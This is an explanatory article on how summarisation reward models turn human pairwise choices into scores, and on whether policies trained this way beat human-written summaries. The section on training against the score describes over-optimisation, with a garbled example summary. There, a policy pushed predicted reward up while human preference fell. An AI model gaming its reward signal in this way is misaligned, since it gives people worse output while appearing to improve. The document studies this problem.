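# Aggregating human preference judgements in reward models for summarisation

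## How does a summarisation model learn from human comparisons?

Automatic summarisation shortens a text while keeping what matters. For years researchers mostly trained summarisation models to imitate summaries that people had written. An alternative is to let a model write several summaries of a text, ask people which is better, and train the model towards the kind they choose. In 2020 the AI company OpenAI did this on a large scale, collecting about 65,000 such choices on posts from the discussion site Reddit. Its paid judges then preferred the trained model's summaries to the posters' own more often than not. Combining so many judgements may explain much of that gain or very little. To tell which, we need to know how the method turns thousands of separate choices into a single standard.

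### Why a human-written summary is a weak target

A text has no single correct summary, because what counts as important depends on who is reading and why. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) had five workers summarise each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had drawn on. The articles averaged 16.59 sentences, of which 5.4 were highlighted by at least one worker, 0.627 by three or more, and 0.028 by all five, or about three sentences in the whole set. When workers were given three questions that each summary had to answer, the average highlighted by three or more rose to 1.392 sentences. That is still low, but it is more than double, so a good part of the disagreement seems to have come from workers having to guess what the reader wanted.

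Summarisation datasets usually supply one human-written summary for each text, called the reference summary. Researchers train the model to imitate this summary and evaluate the model's output against it.

Imitation usually means supervised fine-tuning. Training starts from a language model that already predicts text well and adjusts it until it gives the reference summaries high probability, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the paper behind the OpenAI project, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give several reasons why this falls short. The objective doesn't distinguish an invented fact from a harmless synonym, since both depart from the reference. It also pushes the model to give probability to every reference, including the bad ones. Finally, the model learns by continuing partial summaries written by people but has to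 continue its own when used, so an early mistake can leave it continuing text unlike any in its training.

ROUGE, the standard automatic measure, scores a summary by how many words and word sequences it shares with the reference. It gives no credit for paraphrase, so "they called off their holiday" doesn't match "the trip was cancelled" at all. Kryściński and colleagues compared ROUGE with human ratings of 13 summarisation systems, using five judges per summary. For individual summaries, its correlation with rated relevance, consistency, fluency and coherence was between 0.03 and 0.08, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The rank correlations were around 0.3, which is still weak. Scoring against ten references did not help, and it lowered most of the correlations for individual summaries.

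Stiennon and colleagues measured how often, given two summaries from the same model, a human judge preferred the one with the higher ROUGE score. The rate was about 57% for their imitation-trained models and about 50%, the level of chance, for their model trained on human choices. ROUGE therefore helped slightly in choosing between weaker summaries, but not between better ones.

### The two datasets

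The project's main dataset was TL;DR, a collection of about three million Reddit posts. It is named after "too long; didn't read", the label Reddit users put on short summaries of their own long posts. The reference summaries therefore come from the posters themselves, who often want advice and have no particular duty to be complete. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates and kept only posts from forums that a general reader could follow, with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens so that differences in length would matter less. This left 123,169 posts. About two thirds concern relationships, and 54% come from a single forum, r/relationships.

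CNN/Daily Mail is the older and more widely used collection. Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues (2015) created it in *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* as a large supply of reading tests for machines. They gathered 93,000 articles from CNN and 220,000 from the Daily Mail, along with the bullet-point highlights that both sites publish with their stories. They then blanked out one name in a highlight to make a question that could be answered from the article. Summarisation researchers later used the highlights as reference summaries, although the news sites had not written them for that purpose. OpenAI's team did not train its feedback models on these articles, because copying the first three sentences of a news story already makes a strong summary and leaves a model little to learn. The team instead used the articles to check whether training on Reddit carried over to news.

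### Collecting the comparisons

In a forerunner to the 2020 project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers on human choices for both datasets, using 60,000 judgements for each. Paid annotators picked the best of four summaries, which gave more information per post read than fewer options would have. The researchers asked for choices rather than scores because people in early trials had struggled to score consistently on an absolute scale.

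In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues kept the general plan but moved to pairwise comparisons, asking annotators which of two summaries of the same post was better. They also sent out comparisons in large batches between rounds of training, which left time to check the answers. The 2019 team had gathered judgements continuously while the model trained, and by the time it spotted a poor annotator, some of that person's answers had already been used in training.

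OpenAI reports using about 80 contractors, paid by the hour rather than per summary. Annotators first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities they would have missed if they had already read the post. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The written instructions listed six qualities: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The earlier qualities carried more weight, but there was no fixed rule for trading one against another. Annotators were meant to learn how to do this through practice and feedback.

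The summaries in each pair came from several sources, including the reference, the imitation-trained model and whatever newer models the team had at the time. As those models improved, the team added comparisons of their output and refitted everything on the larger set. The first fit used 10,790 comparisons, and the dataset eventually released holds 64,832.

### Turning choices into a score

The second step fits a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns one number. Stiennon and colleagues built theirs from the imitation-trained summariser by adding a final layer that outputs a score instead of the next word. Their training data contained people's choices between summaries but no target scores, so training required a way to relate scores to choices.

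That link is the Bradley–Terry model, the assumption that the chance of someone preferring one summary to another depends only on the difference between their scores. For a post $x$ and two summaries $y_A$ and $y_B$,

$$P(y_A \text{ beats } y_B) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_A) - r(x,y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of summary $y$ for post $x$, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%.

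Fitting means finding scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The quantity that training reduces, the loss, is

$$\text{loss}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $D$ is the set of comparisons, $y_w$ is the summary the annotator chose, and $y_l$ is the one the annotator rejected. $\theta$ stands for all the reward model's adjustable numbers, $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the comparisons, and the logarithm is natural. The loss depends only on which summary won each comparison, not on how confident the annotator was.

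In one of the Reddit posts, a 20-year-old man is nervous about a first date at the beach. Summary A mentions that this is his first ever date, that the pair will cycle there and that he is nervous. Summary B mentions only that he is going to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, and asks what to bring. Suppose a reward model scores A half a point above B, which means it predicts that annotators will choose A about 62% of the time. The comparison then adds 0.47 to the loss if an annotator chooses A and 0.97 if the annotator chooses B. If A leads by a full point, the predicted share rises to about 73%, so choosing A adds less to the loss (0.31) and choosing B adds more (1.31).

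The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change none of them. Stiennon and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. If summary A scores 0.5 more than B, and B scores 0.5 more than C, then A scores 1 more than C, and the model predicts a 73% chance that a person will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. This lets a limited number of comparisons rank many summaries, but it assumes that people's preferences add up in the same way, which may be false.

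If several annotators judge the same pair and disagree, with $n_A$ choosing A and $n_B$ choosing B, the loss on that pair is lowest when the predicted preference equals the share of votes. This happens at a score difference of $\log(n_A/n_B)$. For example, the best-fitting difference is 1.10 when A wins by three votes to one, but it drops to 0.41 if one more vote for B makes it three to two.

Stiennon and colleagues give a real example of this. A bride-to-be, whose mother left when she was 14, writes about dreading shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covers most of her worries but attributes to her a doubt she never states. The other is accurate but leaves out most of the story. Four annotators preferred the first and three the second, which corresponds to a reward difference of 0.29, or a 57% probability of preferring the first. If one of the three had chosen the first instead, the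 difference would have been 0.92 and the probability 71%.

When a vote is unanimous, no difference between the two summaries' scores fits best, because widening the gap always lowers the loss a little further. In practice this doesn't matter, because Stiennon and colleagues trained for only one pass through their comparisons, and the same parameters have to fit every other pair.

A difference in score therefore measures how predictably people choose, not how much better one summary is. Suppose two summaries are identical except for an obvious typing error in one, and 95 people in 100 pick the clean version. The fitted difference is 2.9, ten times that of the wedding-dress pair. Yet most readers would hardly care about the typing error, while a bride might care a lot if a summary attributed to her a doubt she never expressed.

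### Training the summariser against the score

In the third step, the reward model replaces the annotators. The summariser, called the policy in this literature, starts as a copy of the imitation-trained model. It writes a summary of a post, and the reward model scores the finished text. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusts the policy to make summaries that score better than expected more probable and the rest less probable. OpenAI's runs repeated this a million times, far more than annotators could practically have judged.

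The policy does not train on the raw score, however. The full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}$$

The first term is the reward model's score. In the second, $\pi^{\text{RL}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy in training gives to summary $y$ of post $x$, and $\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model, trained by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), gives to the same summary. If the policy gives a summary a much higher probability than the starting model does, the ratio is large and the reward falls. The coefficient $\beta$ controls the size of this penalty.

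For their larger policy, with 6.7 billion parameters, Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05. At the end of training the log probability ratio averaged 14, so the typical summary was about a million times more probable under the trained policy than under the starting model. Over a summary of 40 tokens, that is a factor of about 1.4 per token. The average penalty was 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 points of reward, so the drift increased the total reward only if it raised the score by more than 0.7 points. A difference of that size corresponds to a predicted preference of about 67% for the higher-scoring summary.

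The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of writing. It also keeps the summaries close to the kind that annotators judged, the only kind on which there is reason to trust the reward model. The researchers tested this second point by training policies against an earlier reward model with progressively weaker penalties. A little optimisation produced summaries that annotators liked better. With more, the predicted scores kept rising while annotators' preference for the summaries fell, until the two were negatively correlated. In one example from OpenAI, the over-optimised summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby".

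A reward model can also improve summaries without reinforcement learning. One can sample, say, 64 summaries from the starting model and keep the one with the highest score. Stiennon and colleagues found that annotators rated summaries from the two methods about the same when their average reward was equal. The advantage of reinforcement learning is that the trained model needs to write only one summary per post.

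### Two ways of combining judgements

"Aggregating human preferences" can mean two different things here, and the evidence for one does not automatically carry over to the other.

In a panel vote, several people judge the same pair and the majority decides. Ziegler and colleagues evaluated their finished summarisers this way. For each of 1,024 articles, three people picked the best summary, and the model with the majority won that article. The panel decides each case separately, before any model is fitted. If the researchers then pass on only the winner, a three-to-two vote is recorded the same way as a five-to-nothing vote.

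The other way to combine judgements is to have many people each judge different pairs and fit one reward model, called a pooled reward model, to all of their choices. Even if nobody has compared two summaries of the gymnastics post, the model may have learned from other people's choices on other posts that summaries tend to lose votes when they leave out the writer's question, and it applies that to the new case. When annotators disagree, it is seldom over the same pair. One prefers the fuller summary of one post, another prefers the terser summary of a similar post, and the fitted scores fall in between.

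In OpenAI's 2020 project, Stiennon and colleagues sent most comparisons to a single annotator. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool, which the team used to check how well people agreed. The 2019 project had five people answer 5% of the questions for the same reason. Stiennon and colleagues mostly used one annotator per comparison so that they could cover more pairs. About 65,000 judgements can cover 65,000 pairs once or fewer than 22,000 pairs three times.

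The loss does not account for who made each choice. Suppose that, across many pairs that differ mainly in fullness, annotators choose the fuller summary 70% of the time. The fitted model then scores the fuller summary about 0.85 higher, whether every annotator prefers more detail 70% of the time or 70% of annotators always prefer more detail and the other 30% always prefer less. In the second case, the fit is in effect a vote between two groups with different tastes. If every summary is compared with every other equally often, the fit produces the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it, on average, to the others.

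Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement and hired annotators because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. Applicants completed a paid trial in which they saw the researchers' choice and the reasons for it immediately after some comparisons. The researchers kept applicants who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough, and later dismissed the weakest. The annotators were therefore not a cross-section of readers, and much of the reward model's training data came from their attempts to apply a standard that a few researchers had set.

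## Did models trained on human comparisons beat human-written summaries?

On Reddit posts, the reward model scored summaries from OpenAI's policies higher than the human-written references, and people who saw both preferred the policies' summaries more often. The people's preferences are much better evidence than the scores. A claim that a trained policy "outscores" human-written summaries could refer to either result. It could also mean that the reward model judges summaries better than a person does, but comparing a policy's summaries with the references can't test that.

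### Higher scores were almost guaranteed

The reference summaries average 0 on the reward model's scale, so any policy whose summaries average above 0 outscores them. According to OpenAI, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the references. But training had optimised the policy for this score, so it would have scored highly whether or not its summaries were good. In the over-optimisation test by Stiennon and colleagues, scores kept rising even as annotators liked the summaries less.

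### How people voted on Reddit posts

In the main test, each model summarised Reddit posts it had not seen in training, and annotators from OpenAI's own pool chose between its summary and the reference. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. The models always chose the most probable next token, which had worked better than picking tokens with some randomness.

The policy with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human comparisons, had a win rate of 61% against the human-written reference summaries, and the policy with 6.7 billion parameters reached about 70%. A model about ten times larger than the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained only to imitate the references, had a win rate of 43%, so its summaries were somewhat worse than the references.

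A win rate of 70% may understate how often the policy had the better summary, because the votes are noisy. In these evaluations, two annotators who judged the same pair agreed 73% of the time. If all pairs were equally difficult, each annotator would have picked the more popular summary about 84% of the time, so even a policy with the more popular summary on every post would win only 84% of votes. Under the same assumption, a policy with a 70% win rate would have the more popular summary on about 80% of posts. These estimates are rough because some pairs are harder to judge than others.

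Stiennon and colleagues also had annotators rate single summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality, and told them to give high overall scores only to summaries that were hard to improve. The 6.7-billion-parameter policy got a 7 overall for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the imitation-trained model of the same size. It beat the imitation-trained models on all four measures, most clearly on coverage. It still made factual errors, and annotators saw room for improvement in more than half of its summaries.

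The feedback policies beat the references, but this doesn't show that comparisons were the best use of the annotators' time. Collecting them took thousands of hours of paid work. A fair baseline would have been a model trained to imitate summaries that the same annotators wrote in a similar number of hours, but the team did not build one because of the cost. The imitation-trained models learned only from summaries written by Reddit users.

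### How much of the win came from length?

OpenAI's annotators tended to prefer longer summaries, which can cover more. The preference looks slight in the released comparisons, where the median chosen summary has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30 (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*). Training amplified this preference, and OpenAI reports that the policies converged to the longest length allowed. A sceptic could therefore suspect that the policies had mostly learned to write longer summaries.

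To check this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the annotators' choices. Its inputs were which system wrote each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. It can be written as

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\!\left(q_A - q_B + c\,\log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

$q_A$ and $q_B$ are fitted numbers for the two systems, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the lengths of their summaries, and $c$ measures how strongly length affects the vote. As before, $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. When the lengths are equal, the logarithm is zero and only the difference between $q_A$ and $q_B$ remains. The length-controlled win rate is the model's prediction for that case.

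For the larger policy, controlling for length lowered the win rate against references from 70% to about 65%. In log-odds, this is a fall from 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounts for roughly a quarter of the lead. If, for illustration, the policy's summaries were typically 25% longer than the references, $c$ would be about 1, and a summary that was 25% longer but otherwise no better would win about 56% of votes. The smaller policy also lost around 5 points but stayed ahead of the references, at roughly 56%.

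The method needs policy and human-written summaries of similar length, or its prediction for equal lengths would be guesswork. The researchers helped ensure this overlap by filtering the references by length. They also plotted quality against length, and the larger policy scored higher than the references at every length they examined. This supports the result without relying on the regression's exact form.

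Controlling for length may not be appropriate at all. Extra words improve a summary when they include the question the writer wanted answered, but not when they repeat what it already says, and the regression treats both cases alike. Even so, 65% is the safer figure to quote, since it doesn't depend on how much a particular group of annotators likes long summaries.

### Did the gain carry over to news?

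The same policies then summarised articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, though only their pretraining had included news. Their summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news, so Stiennon and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 7 instead of direct comparisons. The table gives the average ratings and how much they tended to rise with each extra 100 characters. T5 is a larger model that other researchers had trained to imitate the reference summaries of the news articles.

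| Source of the summaries | Average length (characters) | Average rating | Rise per 100 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Reddit summaries, 6.7B | 127 | 4.41 | 0.38 |
| Human comparisons on Reddit, 6.7B | 175 | 5.25 | 0.87 |
| Imitation of news references, 6.7B | 300 | 5.40 | 0.37 |
| News references | 314 | 5.54 | 0.14 |
| T5 | 316 | 5.92 | 0.30 |

The feedback policy was far better than the model trained to imitate Reddit summaries. On the raw ratings, it did not beat the human-written reference summaries, but it came within 0.3 points of them, which is a strong result for a model that had never been trained to summarise news.

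OpenAI also states that, with length controlled, the policy's news summaries rate higher than the references. The table only partly supports this. At 175 characters, the policy's average length, the trend for the references gives a rating of about 5.35, slightly above the policy's 5.25. The two trends cross near 190 characters. At 200, the policy leads the references by about 0.1 and is within about 0.1 of T5. Extending the policy's trend to 314 characters would give a rating of about 6.5, but it almost never wrote summaries that long, and the extra sentences might not have been as useful. The policy seems to have been about level with the references at the lengths it actually wrote.

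### Later attempts on the same test

OpenAI released its comparisons, and the Reddit test became standard for new training methods. The clearest later confirmation with human judges comes from Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether an AI system could replace the annotators. The researchers had PaLM 2, a large language model, pick the better summary in each of OpenAI's pairs. They showed it each pair in both orders because it tended to favour a summary for its position. They then trained one reward model on the AI's labels and another on the original human labels, and trained a policy against each.

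Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained on human labels to the Reddit references 80% of the time, and those from the policy trained on AI labels 79% of the time. When raters compared the two policies directly, they split evenly. Adding the AI's labels to the human ones brought no improvement. One labelling model, PaLM 2, thus produced as good a summariser as the combined choices of OpenAI's annotators, which bears on how much credit pooling many annotators deserves. However, PaLM 2 had been trained on the writing of a vast number of people, so it is hardly a single judge in the ordinary sense.

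Length played a larger part here. The two policies averaged 161 and 164 characters per summary, compared with 132 for the imitation-trained model they started from. Their win rates against that model were 73% with human labels and 71% with AI labels, but fell to 61% and 59% after a length control similar to OpenAI's. More than half of the lead, measured on the regression's scale, was associated with length. Lee and colleagues call the correction imperfect because it assumes the regression learned the true relation between length and preference. They suggest that training the policies to write summaries of similar length would be a better control.

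Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tried to get more from each human judgement by using written critiques. A critique can explain what is wrong with a summary, while a comparison records only which summary won. The researchers wrote critiques of 100 machine summaries themselves. For each summary, a model produced 20 revisions, and the researchers kept the one whose content was closest to the critique. They then trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to imitate the 100 revisions.

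Human evaluators preferred the result to the Reddit references 51% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-3 without this training and 44% for GPT-3 trained on the unrevised summaries. With only 100 test posts, the standard error was 5 points, so the true figure could easily be a little below half or well above it. Rough parity from 100 critiques is still remarkable, though it took a model about 26 times larger than OpenAI's best summariser of 2020.

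The result held up only partly in a larger follow-up, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023). Hired annotators wrote the critiques, and 100 critiques were no longer enough to beat an existing instruction-trained model. The annotators also wrote new summaries, which evaluators preferred to the Reddit references 72% of the time, and these summaries became the new baseline. A model trained on 5,000 revisions beat them 31.3% of the time. The rate rose to 50.8% when a reward model trained on comparisons picked the best of the model's 64 attempts.

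This follow-up also comes closest to the experiment OpenAI could not afford. For each of 5,000 posts, the same worker chose between two summaries and wrote a summary. GPT-3 trained to imitate the written summaries won only 28.9% of the time against human summaries. Using the comparisons to pick the best of 64 outputs from the instruction-trained model did better than any of the imitation-based methods. The test is imperfect because the two approaches started from different models, writing a summary takes longer than choosing one, and generating 64 outputs takes a lot of computation. Still, it suggests that the advantage of comparisons is not just due to the poor quality of Reddit users' summaries.

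### Training without a separate reward model

A widely used later method drops the reward model as a separate step. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised reward that OpenAI's policies maximise. For any reward model, the policy that does best on that objective satisfies

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on the post}$$

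The score of a summary can therefore be read off from how much more probable the policy makes it than the starting model did. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same post, so the last term cancels. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

$$\text{loss}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

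Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and training doubles the probability of the winning summary and halves that of the losing one. The implied difference in score is 0.5 × log 4, or 0.69, which predicts that people will choose the winner two times in three. The method still pools all the annotators' choices in the same way and changes only how they are used to train the policy.

On the Reddit test, direct preference optimisation (DPO) won about 61% of comparisons with the human-written references, and proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm OpenAI had used, won 57%. The judge was GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, rather than a person. On news articles, without news training, the figures fell to 36% and 26%, so both policies clearly lost to the references. OpenAI's ratings had been more favourable, but the models, the judge and the form of the question all differed.

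### Where the test stands now

Huang and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's procedure with openly available models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, this time with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Win rates over the reference summaries again rose with model size, and the two larger models did better than the 1.3-billion-parameter policy OpenAI had released.

Most recent work uses the test in this form, with an AI judge and small models that are cheap to train. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) has GPT-4 judge 600 test summaries as its standard setup. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) keeps GPT-4 and the original Reddit summaries, while *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a Qwen model as judge and a summariser with only a billion parameters. The aim is to rank training algorithms, so readers can learn little from the win rates about how well today's strongest systems summarise.

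*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports a typical result. Its method moves a handful of sampled outputs step by step towards higher reward and limits the number of steps, whereas older methods penalise drift. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model and GPT-4 as judge, it won 68.1% of comparisons with the reference summaries, compared with 61.2% for DPO, 57.3% for proximal policy optimisation and 48.5% for plain imitation.

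Some researchers have also stopped using human choices. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses automatic checks of whether a summary's facts match the text to choose the preferred summary. Training on these labels improved factual accuracy more than training on the human-labelled comparisons did.

The table collects the win rates against the original Reddit references.

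| Study | Training | Judge | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human comparisons, 1.3B | People | 61% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Human comparisons, 6.7B | People | 70% (65% at equal length) |
| Scheurer and colleagues, 2022 | 100 written critiques, 175B | People | 51% |
| Lee and colleagues | Human comparisons | People | 80% |
| Lee and colleagues | AI comparisons | People | 79% |
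| Rafailov and colleagues | DPO | GPT-4 | 61% |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* | Value gradient flow, 2.8B | GPT-4 | 68% |

The rows can't be read as a trend, because the starting models and judges differ between studies. The choice of judge alone can reverse a result. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO directly with proximal policy optimisation, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose them 47% of the time when prompted only to pick the better summary, and 54% when the prompt also mentioned conciseness. The researchers used the second prompt for their main results because they had noticed that, with the first, GPT-4 favoured long and repetitive summaries more than people did.

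The spread is even wider in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where three AI judges assessed the same trained one-billion-parameter summariser. Its win rate was 78.5% according to GPT-4.1 Nano, 60.0% according to the reward model Skywork and 43.7% according to Google's Gemma 3. The evidence that people prefer summaries from trained models therefore still comes mainly from the human votes collected by OpenAI and Google.

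## Were the human-written summaries a fair standard to beat?

The human-written references were not a demanding standard. The Reddit references were written by users to summarise their own posts, and the news references were website highlights that OpenAI's annotators liked less than the first three sentences of the article. Beating these references shows that a model writes better summaries than those in the dataset, but not how it compares with a person who has the time and a reason to write a good one. In a large 2026 test that made this second comparison, the human writers won.

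### Three copied sentences beat the news references

Stiennon and colleagues had annotators rate the reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, and the first three sentences of the articles, on a scale of 1 to 7. The first three sentences averaged 6.23 and the reference summaries 5.54.

Length explains much of the copied sentences' higher score. They averaged 475 characters, about 50% more than the references' 314. A linear regression estimated that each extra 100 characters added 0.34 points to the copied sentences' score. Cutting them to the length of the references should therefore lower their score by about 0.55 points to 5.68, still slightly above the references. The researchers had even asked annotators to give flow less weight when judging news, to avoid penalising references that began as bullet points.

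To check that the annotators had not made a mistake, the researchers read a sample of 143 judgements. In 20, the annotator had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher than the reference. The reference scored higher by a similar margin in only seven. Leaving out the 20 would have raised the references' relative score by about half a point, so a minority of very poor references accounted for most of the shortfall.

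Of those 20 references, 13 left out a key point of the article. The news sites often wrote their highlights for readers who had already seen the headline, which the dataset does not include. Ten references, including at least three of those 13, added information that was not in the article. This information may well have been true, but annotators saw only the article and treated the additions as made up. Stiennon and colleagues found the annotators' judgements reasonable and warned against treating the highlights as reference summaries.

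This affects how to interpret the news result from OpenAI's Reddit-trained policy. The policy's summaries had an average rating of 5.25, close to that of the references but almost a full point below that of three sentences copied from the article, although they were much shorter than either.

### The Reddit references were uneven

Copying doesn't work as well on Reddit, where simple extracts scored poorly with OpenAI's annotators, but the references there have other problems. In the post about the beach date, the man writes that this is his first date ever, and that he once had a girlfriend for three years without any actual dating. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which would probably make a reader think he is newly single. The policy's summary describes his situation correctly. OpenAI chose the example because it was short, not because the reference was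 misleading.

Soon after the paper came out, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote in *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that beating the references does not imply that the model is superhuman, because the references vary in quality. Suppose that 40% of the references are careless and the policy beats those 95% of the time. It then needs to win only 53% of comparisons with the careful ones to reach 70% overall.

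OpenAI's ratings are consistent with this reading. If the 23% of references that got the top mark were all among the 60% that were written carefully, then about 38% of the careful references got it, not far below the 45% of the larger policy's summaries that did.

Hired annotators in the 2023 study by Scheurer and colleagues wrote summaries that beat the Reddit references 72% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's policy did (70%). Under the Bradley–Terry model, these two figures imply that the policy would win about 48% of comparisons with the hired annotators. The 80% that Lee and colleagues reported for Google's policy implies a win rate of 61%. The evaluators and the lengths of the summaries differed between these studies, so neither estimate is very reliable. Still, they suggest that the policies performed close to the level of paid writers.

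### The evaluators had also trained the model

In the same discussion, the blogger nostalgebraist raised a different worry. The people who judged the final summaries seemed to be the ones whose choices had trained the reward model, which nostalgebraist called a variant of "evaluating on training data". Even though the posts were new, the policy could have learned these judges' tastes. If they happened to like a certain way of opening a summary, for example, the policy could learn to use it and they would then reward it. The Reddit users and the imitation-trained models had no chance to learn what these judges liked.

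OpenAI's best reply is that researchers also judged some of the pairs in the final evaluation and agreed with the annotators 73% of the time, as often as annotators agreed with each other. The policy is therefore unlikely to have won by appealing to tastes that only the annotators shared.

However, the researchers were not independent readers, since they had chosen and trained the annotators to share their standard for a good summary. If that standard was unusual, the annotators would have learned it, the policy would have learned it from them, and the agreement rate would have been just as high.

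An agreement rate also does not show which summaries the researchers preferred overall. Suppose annotators choose the policy's summary in 70 of 100 pairs and a researcher disagrees with them on 27. If the policy had won all 27 of those pairs, the researcher gives it only 43 wins and prefers the references overall. If the disagreements are split evenly in both directions, the researcher also gives the policy about 70 wins. The second case is much more plausible, but a win rate from the researchers' own votes would have been better evidence than the agreement rate.

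Hagendorff and Fabi (2023), in *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback*, recommend recruiting new people to rate the final summaries and training them the same way as the first group. That would show whether the policy had learned the habits of particular annotators, but not whether the shared standard suits readers who have never seen the instructions. Their other proposal, a baseline of judgements from handpicked experts in language or in the subject of the text, may therefore matter more. They doubt that OpenAI's researchers could fill this role without help, since the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons the researchers had discussed, but Hagendorff and Fabi point out that people in groups tend to conform, so the agreed answer is not necessarily better.

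Google's later experiment largely answers nostalgebraist's objection. Lee and colleagues used their own raters, who also preferred the trained policy to the references, so the result does not depend on one group of contractors, though it still depends on the Reddit references.

Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged that they lacked a baseline trained on an equally costly set of human-written summaries. Nostalgebraist asked for a similar test, in which the annotators' work would be added to the Reddit data and a model trained on it by ordinary imitation, to see how much of the gap remained. Such a set would also have provided better references for the models to beat. Stiennon and colleagues argued that comparisons should scale better to tasks where writing a good example takes great skill or time. They may be right, but writing a short summary of a Reddit post is not that kind of task.

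### Current models against careful human summaries

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models of spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. The texts were longer and more varied than Reddit posts, and the human summaries included editors' synopses of novels and the EU's official summaries of its laws. For each of 1,820 texts, three annotators saw the human summary and the five model summaries in random order, without knowing that one was human. They ranked all six and rated each from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

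The human summaries won between 66% and 90% of comparisons with the individual models. They scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, while GPT and Claude scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher on coherence. Length does not explain the human advantage, because the human summaries were shorter relative to the source. The human summaries did slightly better when the models were the judges, winning 70% to 95% of the time, excluding each model's judgements of its own work.

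The models might have seen these human summaries in training, since all five datasets are public. Liu and colleagues therefore hired 81 people to write 120 new ones. The writers had up to two hours per text, followed the same instructions as the models and could not use AI. The table shows how far the human summaries led the average of the five models, on the same 24 texts from each dataset.

| Texts | Informativeness, existing summaries | Informativeness, new summaries | Faithfulness, existing summaries | Faithfulness, new summaries |
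|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese web novels | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Research papers, for the general public | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Several news articles on one event | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Videos of academic talks | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| EU laws in 24 languages | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The lead grew in every row. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' earlier exposure to the existing summaries had hidden part of the gap. A simpler possibility is that the new writers did better because they followed the same instructions as the models, while the earlier writers had never seen those instructions. Either way, reasonably educated people with enough time and clear instructions wrote better summaries than the models did. With 24 texts per dataset, though, an increase of 0.03 to 0.09 points in any single row could be due to chance.

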